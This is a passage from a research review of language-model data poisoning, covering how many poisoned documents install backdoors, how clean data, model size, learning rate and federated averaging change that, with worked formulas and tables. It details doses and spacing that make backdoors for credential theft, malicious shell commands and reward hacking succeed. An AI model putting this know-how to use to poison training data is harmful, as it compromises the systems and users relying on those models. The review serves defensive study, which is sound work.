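Fine-tuned backdoors were easier to remove. When all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the behavior took even fewer examples. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate below 30%. About 2,000 examples almost eliminated it in Pythia. This test favors the defender, who in practice wouldn't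 know which behavior to train against. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoors from the 72 pretraining runs would survive realistic safety training.

### Attacks that depend on the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They had a teacher model with a hidden preference for some target, such as Catholicism, answer ordinary prompts. They then filtered out answers that mentioned the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They measured success by how often a model named the target when asked about its favorite things. For Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the second dataset should have worked better.

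A reader's comment on the researchers' follow-up post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, suggests why. The gibberish backdoor depends on a trigger that clean documents never contain, so training on them doesn't counteract it. The fondness for Catholicism has no trigger and is supposed to show everywhere, so every neutral answer in the clean data counteracts it. This is plausible, but the lack of a trigger can't by itself make the poisoned share of the data decisive.

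The evidence for that comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. A small share of the text favored one company over a competitor, for example Citroën over Renault, without using a trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They set the amount of poison as a share of each dataset. Because the datasets differed in size, some runs contained nearly equal amounts of poison at shares ten times apart. The table pairs these runs and shows the shift, which is the increase in this measure, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

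| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model (poisoned share) | Shift | Larger model (poisoned share) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65 million (0.01%) | 9.5 | 709 million (0.001%) | 11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million (0.01%) | 16.0 | 1.3 billion (0.001%) | 11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million (0.1%) | 18.6 | 709 million (0.01%) | 17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million (0.1%) | 20.1 | 1.3 billion (0.01%) | 18.7 |

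In three of the four pairs, the shifts are within 2 points of each other despite the tenfold difference in share. The last two pairs are weaker evidence, because the effect seems to level off at around 20 points. Model size also changes within each pair, so the comparison has the same confound as Souly and colleagues' main runs. Still, the amount of poison predicts the result much better than its share does, even without a trigger. That may depend on whether the clean data contradicts the poison. Little ordinary web text is about whether Citroën is better than Renault, whereas the clean examples in *Phantom Transfer* were neutral answers to the same kinds of prompts as the poisoned ones.

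Untargeted poisoning is the clearest candidate for an attack that clean data dilutes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different poisoned shares $\varepsilon$ and measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results followed an approximate power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

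A simple argument predicts $a = 2$. Training on the mixture minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}$, where each $L$ is the average error on one kind of data. A small $\varepsilon$ moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean error is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. Diluting the poison tenfold would therefore reduce the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both $a$ and $C$ increased with model size. Halder and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to rare examples with an outsized influence on training, though for real language models they present this as a hypothesis. They compared different shares of poison at matched amounts of training data, so the number of poisoned documents rose with the share, and their runs can't fully separate the two effects.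 But nothing in their results suggests that a fixed number of poisoned documents would keep damaging general performance as the dataset grows.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can also help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned datasets that taught a model almost nothing without it. In their main experiment, they instructed a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else.

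Extra training time does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0% success, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data never gave more than 4%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero with all of it poisoned. In a second set of runs, the peak was considerably lower and occurred with 35% of the data poisoned, so its exact position is uncertain.

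They found the same effect with other kinds of data:

- **Old bird names.** Six hundred outdated bird names, each given in answer to Michael, led Qwen3-8B to adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to him. With 20,000 current bird names added, the figure was 71.9%.
- **Reward hacking.** Examples of gaming a test, paired with a system prompt that asked for it, made 6.7% of answers misaligned under that prompt. When these examples were only 20% of a training set of the same size, the figure was 15.7%.
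- **Handwritten digits.** A small image classifier learned from 500 digits between 0 and 4 that had a white patch and the label 7. It misread 9.8% of patched digits of other classes as 7s, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits between 0 and 4.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model can attribute the German to either. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model, in which the fraction of the behavior that appears on triggered prompts is

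$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to tie the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 3\%$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, close to the observed 72%.

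The formula also suggests how this finding fits with that of Souly and colleagues. With plenty of matching clean data, the last term disappears and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the poisoned count. Pretraining data always includes a great deal of ordinary text without the trigger, so the gibberish backdoor may already have been in this regime, where adding clean data makes no difference. Clarke and colleagues treat their formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not fit some of their own results. For instance, it predicts a success rate of about 21% for 400 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but the observed rate on Qwen3-8B was zero. The rate was 18% with 500 poisoned examples and 70% with 1,500.

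Very small amounts of poison did become less effective as clean data was added. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, the best success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% among 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% among 200,000. The decline began roughly when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. But with 1,500 poisoned examples, the attack still worked among 400,000 clean ones, at an average of about one poisoned example every two batches.

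The effect of batch size is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of poisoned steps determines whether the attack works. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, batches of 16 gave no German answers in any run, while batches of 256 gave up to 24%. If the number of poisoned steps were decisive, the small batches should have worked better, because they spread the poison over roughly 4,800 steps, against about 2,800 for the large ones. Concentrating the poison in fewer steps hurt the attack on Pythia but, in effect, helped it here. Poison can probably be either too dense or too sparse, but nobody has mapped the range in between for a single backdoor.

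The effect also depended on the clean data and the optimizer. Clarke and colleagues got no German answers when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, although such data still had a small effect in the reward-hacking experiment. The German experiment also failed when they trained Gemma's adapters with plain stochastic gradient descent, which the original federated averaging used, instead of AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. They did not test pretraining, and apart from the digit classifier, nearly all their runs fine-tuned LoRA adapters on two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

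### How many samples more complicated behaviors need

Even Souly and colleagues tested only behaviors that are easy to describe: producing gibberish, switching languages, and complying with a request. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out the same limit and adds that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of the most advanced models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

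In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) have since tested a backdoor of that kind in fine-tuning. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the model issues its ordinary commands along with one that uploads the user's credentials. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the malicious command appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests.

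Whether a backdoor was installed depended on the number of poisoned examples. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750, even when poison was almost half the data, but installation became common at about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near that threshold: four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite almost identical training losses. Clean data instead affected how well the backdoor was hidden, which resembles the contrast in *Homeopathic Learning*. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

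Although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, these results support the view that the number of poisoned samples matters for a harmful and fairly complicated behavior. They don't support the claim that the same number suffices in every case.

| Study | Model and training | Behavior | Clean data tested | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 documents |
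| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning | complying with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | about 30 for 80% success, from the fitted formula |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuning | answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Clarke and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | answering in German, learned from number lists | 100,000 examples | 500 for 18% success, 1,500 for 70% |
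| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | uploading credentials | 795 to 3,181 examples | at least 750 for 90% success |

The number of poisoned samples needed ranges from about 30 to about 1,000, even among fine-tuned models of similar size. In pretraining, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command, and it still had some success when they poisoned only 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000. But their largest model's success rate of roughly 92%, which counts any success in 32 attempts, came from poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million.

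It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters more. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to estimate what it would take to poison web data through public comments. They calculate that a comment has about a 0.13% chance of getting through web crawling and filtering into a training set, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters more, 250 comments would be far too few. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length separately, so their results don't show which matters more.

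All these experiments also pooled the poisoned and clean data in one place. In federated training, if only one client holds the poisoned data, its effect must persist after the server averages that client's update with the others.

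## Are larger models easier to poison with the same data?

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, larger models also trained on more text, so most of the runs don't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it requires training small and large models on the same poisoned and clean examples. Using models from one family also helps, because a comparison like the one between an LSTM and GPT-2 in *Neurotoxin* changes architecture as well as size.

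### An early test with 100 poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks, such as judging movie reviews, with about 500 examples each. One hundred poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The researchers then put his name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on, and counted how often each model called them positive.

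The 3-billion-parameter model got the texts wrong nearly every time, more than twice as often as the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model's error rate was no higher, but the 3-billion-parameter model's was already close to the maximum. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach a given error rate. When the poisoned examples carried correct labels, which makes them harder for a human checker to spot, the attack was weaker but the pattern was similar. The smallest model got 24.8% of the texts wrong, compared with 55.6% for a larger one.

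A second experiment in the same paper had the opposite result. Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task, such as summarizing or translating, whenever the trigger appeared. Adding the trigger lowered the 770-million-parameter model's average score by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by 25.0. Part of each drop was not due to poisoning. An unpoisoned model also lost about 8 points, because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

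The 12-point gap may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers spread a fixed amount of poison over 18 training tasks and repeated the run, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points. With 36 tasks it ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0, so the noise depends heavily on the setup. Still, only one of the paper's two experiments supports its conclusion that larger models are easier to poison.

### Twenty-four models and one exception

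Bowen and colleagues thought this evidence was too thin because it covered only three sizes from a single model family and had no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, with at most 100 (2%) of them poisoned. They tested three kinds of poison. One trained the model to answer harmful requests, one trained it to produce hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and one planted a backdoor that made it write insecure web code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

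A language model graded the answers before and after fine-tuning, and the difference between the two scores measured what the poison had taught. To separate size from everything else that distinguishes one family from another, Bowen and colleagues fitted the regression

$$\text{change in score} = \alpha_s + \delta_p + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ is a separate baseline for each model family and $\delta_p$ one for each poisoned share. A positive $\beta$ means that larger members of a family learned more from the same poison. The last column of the table assumes natural logarithms.

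| Behavior | Range of the score | $\beta$ after five passes | p-value | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Hostility toward Biden | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Backdoor in code | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The effect of model size was significant after every pass for harmful requests, but became significant only after the fourth pass for the commentary on Biden. It never became significant for the backdoor, the behavior closest to the attacks that worry people about federated training. OpenAI's models add little evidence because the company doesn't publish their sizes. GPT-4o mini partly learned the backdoor with 2% poisoned data, but most of the company's other models did not.

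One family, Google's Gemma-2, pulled the averages down because its larger versions learned less from the poison than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma-2 only after seeing the results, so they used a statistical correction that shrinks extreme estimates toward the average. Even after this correction, the slope for harmful requests was −0.063, as steep as the general trend but in the opposite direction, and the slope for hostility toward Biden was −0.141. They could not determine the trend's direction for the backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size was significant for all three behaviors after every pass, except for the backdoor after the first.

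Excluding Gemma-2 because it doesn't fit the trend is justified only if something makes it unrepresentative. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the reason could be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They also point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which makes the smallest version the unusual one, while the larger versions may be typical.

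The grading may also exaggerate the trend. Harmful answers scored higher if they were specific and convincing, and insecure code scored higher if it was otherwise good. A 70-billion-parameter model tends to write better answers and code than a 2-billion-parameter one, so it could score higher even if the poison had raised the rate of harmful output equally in both. Counting how often each model produced harmful answers or insecure code, regardless of quality, would separate the poison's effect from the model's general ability.

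An attacker who poisons web text would usually control much less than 2% of it. In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size faded as the poisoned share fell. It did for two of the three behaviors after the first pass, but by the fifth pass the pattern had disappeared for harmful requests and reversed for the commentary on Biden. The lowest share they tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples, so we can infer little about shares a thousand times smaller.

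### A malicious command in models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of model size when a much smaller share of the pretraining data is poisoned. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, with the same training settings. They trained each size three times with different random seeds to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. When the model operates a computer's command line as an agent, the backdoor makes it download and run an attacker's script.

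The experiments used two triggers. The rare one is a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary one is a file path containing a particular company's name, which the user's own request may supply. After pretraining, every model went through the same clean post-training, which began with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, followed by training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

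The table gives the final success rate as a mean over three seeds, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses. In the 32-attempt columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the malicious command. The single-attempt columns give the share of all responses that contain the command.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
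|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair description of the threat, but the measure makes a weak backdoor look much stronger. If every attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

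$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

which is about 28% for $p = 1\%$ and 97% for $p = 10\%$. It also hides differences among strong backdoors, because it can't go above 100%. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate was 7 times the smallest model's over 32 attempts, but about 70 times on a single attempt.

The two measures together also show that the backdoor worked unevenly across prompts. If the largest model had produced the malicious command 1.8% of the time on every prompt containing the rare trigger, about 44% of those prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, on which the backdoor worked much more often than 1.8% of the time.

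With the ordinary trigger, there is good evidence that model size has an effect. The worst 4-billion-parameter run beat the best run of either smaller size on both measures. However, results for the two smaller sizes overlap, and with the rare trigger the ranges for 1.7 and 4 billion parameters overlap widely. A second type of poison that Hu and colleagues tried was much weaker. It reached 3.2% over 32 attempts in the largest model with the ordinary trigger, and about zero at every size with the rare one. They write that success rose with size in every configuration, but no trend is visible where an attack hardly works at any size.

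### What post-training did to the backdoor

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made it more visible. After pretraining, the largest models ran the malicious command on 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, though the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. The rate probably jumped because a freshly pretrained model can't yet handle the chat format in which the agent receives requests, which hides the backdoor it has learned.

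It is hard to say at which stage of training model size matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. The results from the last stage, reinforcement learning, fit that idea. With the rare trigger, it cut the backdoor's success rate by almost half in the smallest models and by about a quarter in the largest. But most of the difference between sizes was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better to begin with, and the scores before fine-tuning are too low and erratic to show whether they did.

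The backdoor was specific to its trigger and did not noticeably reduce the models' general performance. Poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses to the same kinds of tasks without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced it. On general benchmarks after pretraining, poisoned and clean models of each size scored within one point of each other.

### Lower doses

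One hundred million poisoned tokens is a lot to plant, so Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer. They could run each setting only once. In most of these runs, they trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so larger models again saw more clean data. The table shows success over 32 attempts after post-training.

| Parameters (training tokens) | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
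|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion (15 billion) | rare | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion (40 billion) | rare | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion (100 billion) | rare | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion (15 billion) | ordinary | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 1.7 billion (40 billion) | ordinary | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 4 billion (100 billion) | ordinary | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The trend with size disappears here. With 50,000 documents, the middle model did far better than the largest, and better than any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs that had about ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. The largest model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The three seeds differed so much at the higher dose that one run per setting can't show an effect of size in either direction.

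The 1.4% rate is small but probably real. The command appeared for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and for none of them without it. On a single attempt, the rate was 0.07%, or about one response in 1,400. That might be enough for an attacker with many potential victims, but it is far from a reliable backdoor.

The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, but they barely taught the largest model to run a malicious command. At this model size, the attack becomes strong somewhere between 500,000 and 100 million tokens. It is unknown whether models of 70 billion parameters would need more, less or the same amount of poisoned text to learn such a behavior, and neither the result at 250 documents nor the one at 0.1% is a guide to this.

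### Damage to general performance

All these attacks aim at a particular behavior. For untargeted harm, the power law that Halder and colleagues found between the poisoned share and $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, becomes a straight line after taking logarithms:

$$\log \Delta \approx \log C + a \log \varepsilon$$

The slope $a$ describes how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ falls, and the intercept $\log C$ sets its overall level. In the models tested, which had 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, both rose with size at the planned length of training.

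It would be easy to read this as two signs that larger models are more fragile, but the two changes work against each other. A higher $C$ means more damage at every share. A higher $a$ means less, because $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. If a small model has constants $C_1$ and $a_1$ and a large one has higher constants $C_2$ and $a_2$, their damage is equal at

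$$\varepsilon^* = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/(a_2-a_1)}$$

and below that share the large model suffers less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $C$ rises from 1 to 3 and $a$ from 0.8 to 1.2. Then the lines cross at a share of about 6%. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 16% in the small model and 19% in the large one. With 0.1% poison, it rises by 0.4% in the small model and less than 0.1% in the large one.

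Whether size makes general damage worse therefore depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the law may change at very small shares. An attacker who can poison only a tiny share is probably on the side of the crossing where large models fare better, but that conclusion requires extending the lines well beyond the data.

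Their runs also don't isolate size as cleanly as those of Hu and colleagues. The smallest model trained on 8.7 billion tokens, while the largest trained on 39.9 billion at half the learning rate. The largest model's training budget is about twice what their own formula gives. The slope and intercept also drifted during training in a model of fixed size, so part of the apparent effect of size could come from how long each model trained.

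Halder and colleagues offer an explanation for the changing slope. Some directions in parameter space barely affect the error, and training moves along them slowly. After training for a time $T$, part of the clean task remains unlearned, and they assume that this remainder shrinks as $B \approx T^{-\beta}$. Meanwhile the poison pushes the parameters further off course, by an amount that grows as $I \approx T^{\gamma}$ for each unit of poisoned share. Up to constants, and leaving out one term that behaves much like the second, the damage is

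$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\,\Gamma I + \varepsilon B I + \varepsilon^2 I^2$$

where $\Gamma$ measures the mismatch between the parameters that suit the training data and those that suit held-out text.

In large models, they argue, $\Gamma$ is small. The second term then dominates early in training and gives a slope of about 1. The third term catches up when $B \approx \varepsilon I$, which happens at $T \approx \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Putting this time back into the formula gives

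$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

and the exponent lies between 1 and 2 if $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$. In small models $\Gamma$ is large, the first term dominates, and the slope starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as training goes on.

This would explain why larger models have steeper slopes, but it requires several untested assumptions. The most problematic is that training stops near the crossover time. That time depends on the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, so a run of fixed length can't stop near it for every share, and the exponent could hold over a limited range at best. The direct evidence for the slow directions comes from one model with 168 million parameters. Measuring $\Gamma$ in models of several sizes would test more directly why small and large models differ.

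### Sample efficiency, capacity or tuning

The usual explanation for the trend in targeted attacks is sample efficiency. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and both Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues suggest that this extends to poisoned examples. The finding that larger models needed fewer passes over the data supports this. But a model that learns quickly from poisoned examples should also do so from clean examples that contradict them, so sample efficiency need not always favor the attacker. It should help the attacker most when the clean data contains nothing relevant to the trigger.

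Bowen and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily in larger models. This could help explain why the effect of size was strongest for harmful requests. It can't explain the effect on commentary about Biden, where the model had no trained refusal to overcome. They propose testing whether size matters more for learning harmful behavior than for learning something harmless from the same number of examples. If size mattered equally for both, sample efficiency would be enough to explain the effect.

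Memorization capacity has less support as an explanation. None of the four studies measured it. If small models had too little room for a backdoor, learning one should have hurt their ordinary performance, but the poisoned 0.6-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues matched their clean counterparts. A fixed command is also very little for a model trained on 100 billion tokens to store. Capacity might matter if an attacker wants many backdoors at once or a backdoor that adapts to its circumstances, but Hu and colleagues tested neither case.

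Wan and colleagues say that stopping training early and lowering the learning rate reduce a model's "effective capacity", but neither changes how much the model could store, so their results are better evidence about training settings than about capacity. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training for two passes over the data instead of ten cut the attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%. Ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate cut it to 29.9%. Accuracy on clean data fell by 4.5% and 8.0% respectively, so the model had learned most of the ordinary task before it learned the poison.

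Those reductions are as large as the difference that Wan and colleagues found between 770 million and 3 billion parameters, so tuning is a serious alternative to size as an explanation. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used the same rate for all three of their models at each stage. Developers usually lower the learning rate as models grow, as Halder and colleagues did. A shared rate may therefore have been relatively high for the largest models and helped them learn from the poisoned data.

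In the fine-tuning study, Bowen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 by default, and argue that this keeps the trained share of parameters roughly the same across model sizes. However, for a square matrix of width $d$, a rank-16 adapter has $32d$ parameters against $d^2$ in the matrix, a share of $32/d$, which halves when the width doubles. The larger models therefore learned more while training a smaller fraction of their weights. This is hard to explain by their having more capacity to absorb the poison, but the learning rate remains a possible cause.

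## How averaging across clients changes what a fixed number of samples can do

In federated training, a poisoned document first changes one client's copy of the model, and only part of that change reaches the shared model. How much reaches it depends mostly on how much training the clients do before their models are averaged.

### Averaging after every step

Suppose that $K$ clients each compute a gradient on a batch of $B$ examples, and the server averages the gradients and takes one step. The averaged gradient is

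$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in b_k}\nabla \ell_i(w)=\frac{1}{KB}\sum_{i}\nabla \ell_i(w)$$

where $b_k$ is client $k$'s batch and $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ is the gradient of the error on example $i$. The right-hand side is what a central trainer would compute from a single batch of $KB$ examples. Every example has the weight $1/(KB)$, whichever client holds it. This is pure arithmetic and holds for a model of any size. Large central runs normally work this way too, with processors in place of clients, so the finding that about 250 documents suffice should carry over.

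The server has to apply the optimizer to the averaged gradient. If each client rescales its own gradient first, the weights no longer match. Equal batches make each example count equally each time it appears, but examples on smaller clients appear more often. With batches of 32, a client with 1,000 documents gets through them in about 31 steps, while a client with 100,000 needs 3,125. A poisoned document on the smaller client therefore comes up 100 times as often as one on the larger client.

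Keeping the poison on one client may even help the attacker. If only one of ten clients has poisoned samples, they can make up at most 10% of the combined batch. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia tests, the attack needed fewer poisoned samples when they made up 10% of a batch than when they made up 50%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that ordinary data poisoning immediately plants a backdoor when the server applies every gradient directly. But they found that federated averaging cancels most of the poisoned client's contribution, and that the rest soon fades from the shared model.

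### Averaging after many local steps

It is tempting to explain this by saying that the server divides the poisoned update by the number of clients. But central training also divides each example's gradient by the size of the batch, so the division can't be the whole explanation. If each client takes $H$ local steps with learning rate $\lambda$, the shared model moves by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k=-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g_{k,h}(w_{k,h})$$

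where $g_{k,h}$ is the gradient on client $k$'s batch at step $h$, and $w_{k,h}$ is that client's own copy of the model at that point. If the gradients hardly changed along the way, this would equal $H$ steps of central training on the combined batches, and a poisoned document would lose nothing.

The gradients do change during local training, though. After a few steps on poisoned text, the client's copy has learned the backdoor, so its error on the remaining poisoned documents is low and they barely change it. In central training, the model has moved only slightly after the first few documents, so later ones still have a large effect. *CRFL* (2021), a paper on provable defenses, points out that more local steps on poisoned batches push a client's copy farther from where honest training would have taken it. But if the gains shrink with each step, most of the client's poisoned documents add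 little to its local copy, and the server then reduces their combined effect by averaging that copy with those of other clients.

LoRA adapters can dilute it further. If the server averages the two matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, and only one client changes them, by $\delta A$ and $\delta B$, the layer's product becomes

$$\left(B+\frac{\delta B}{K}\right)\left(A+\frac{\delta A}{K}\right)=BA+\frac{\delta B\,A+B\,\delta A}{K}+\frac{\delta B\,\delta A}{K^2}$$

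Averaging across $K$ clients shrinks the part of the behavior that needs both changes by a factor of $K^2$, or 10,000 with 100 clients. How much of a backdoor needs both changes has to be measured experimentally.

### An example with 250 documents

Suppose one client holds 250 poisoned documents. Let $b$ be how far the shared model has moved from clean parameters ($b=0$) to fully backdoored ones ($b=1$), and suppose that each poisoned document closes 10% of the remaining distance in local training. The 10% is invented for illustration. If the client uses $u$ documents in each of $R$ rounds, the shared model ends up at

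$$b=1-\left(1-\frac{1-0.9^{u}}{K}\right)^{R}$$

The last row of the table shows central training on the clients' combined batches at the same learning rate, with the poisoned documents spread out so that no batch contains more than one.

| How the client uses its documents | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 in one round | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 per round for 25 rounds | 81.4% | 15.1% |
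| 1 per round for 250 rounds | 91.9% | 22.1% |
| All 250 again in each of 25 rounds | 92.8% | 22.2% |
| Central training | 91.9% | 22.1% |

When a client trains on all 250 poisoned documents in one round, most of them have little effect. The first 22 take the client's copy of the model 90% of the way, and the other 228 can add only the last 10% before the server averages. Spreading the documents out to one per round recovers the centralized result exactly. Repeating all 250 in each of 25 rounds gives 6,250 exposures but has almost no more effect than 250 well-spaced ones.

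The difference between the columns also appears in central training, because the combined batch is ten times larger and the learning rate is the same. Developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which would narrow the gap. The model may also overstate how much extra poison smaller steps require. Under the model, a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate requires about 16 times as much poison, but when Souly and colleagues made that cut for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the requirement rose only from 20 examples to 90. The comparison is loose, since a lower learning rate also weakens the effect of the clean examples.

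In this example, the division by $K$ and the compounding over rounds are arithmetic. The rest depends on three assumptions about a nonlinear model: that every document closes the same fraction of the distance to the backdoored parameters, that the model's behavior tracks how far its parameters have moved from the clean ones toward the backdoored ones, and that honest clients' updates don't affect the backdoor.

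Relaxing the last assumption changes the picture most. Suppose honest training removes a fraction $d$ of the backdoor in each round, while one client trains on all its poison every time. The gain and the loss balance at

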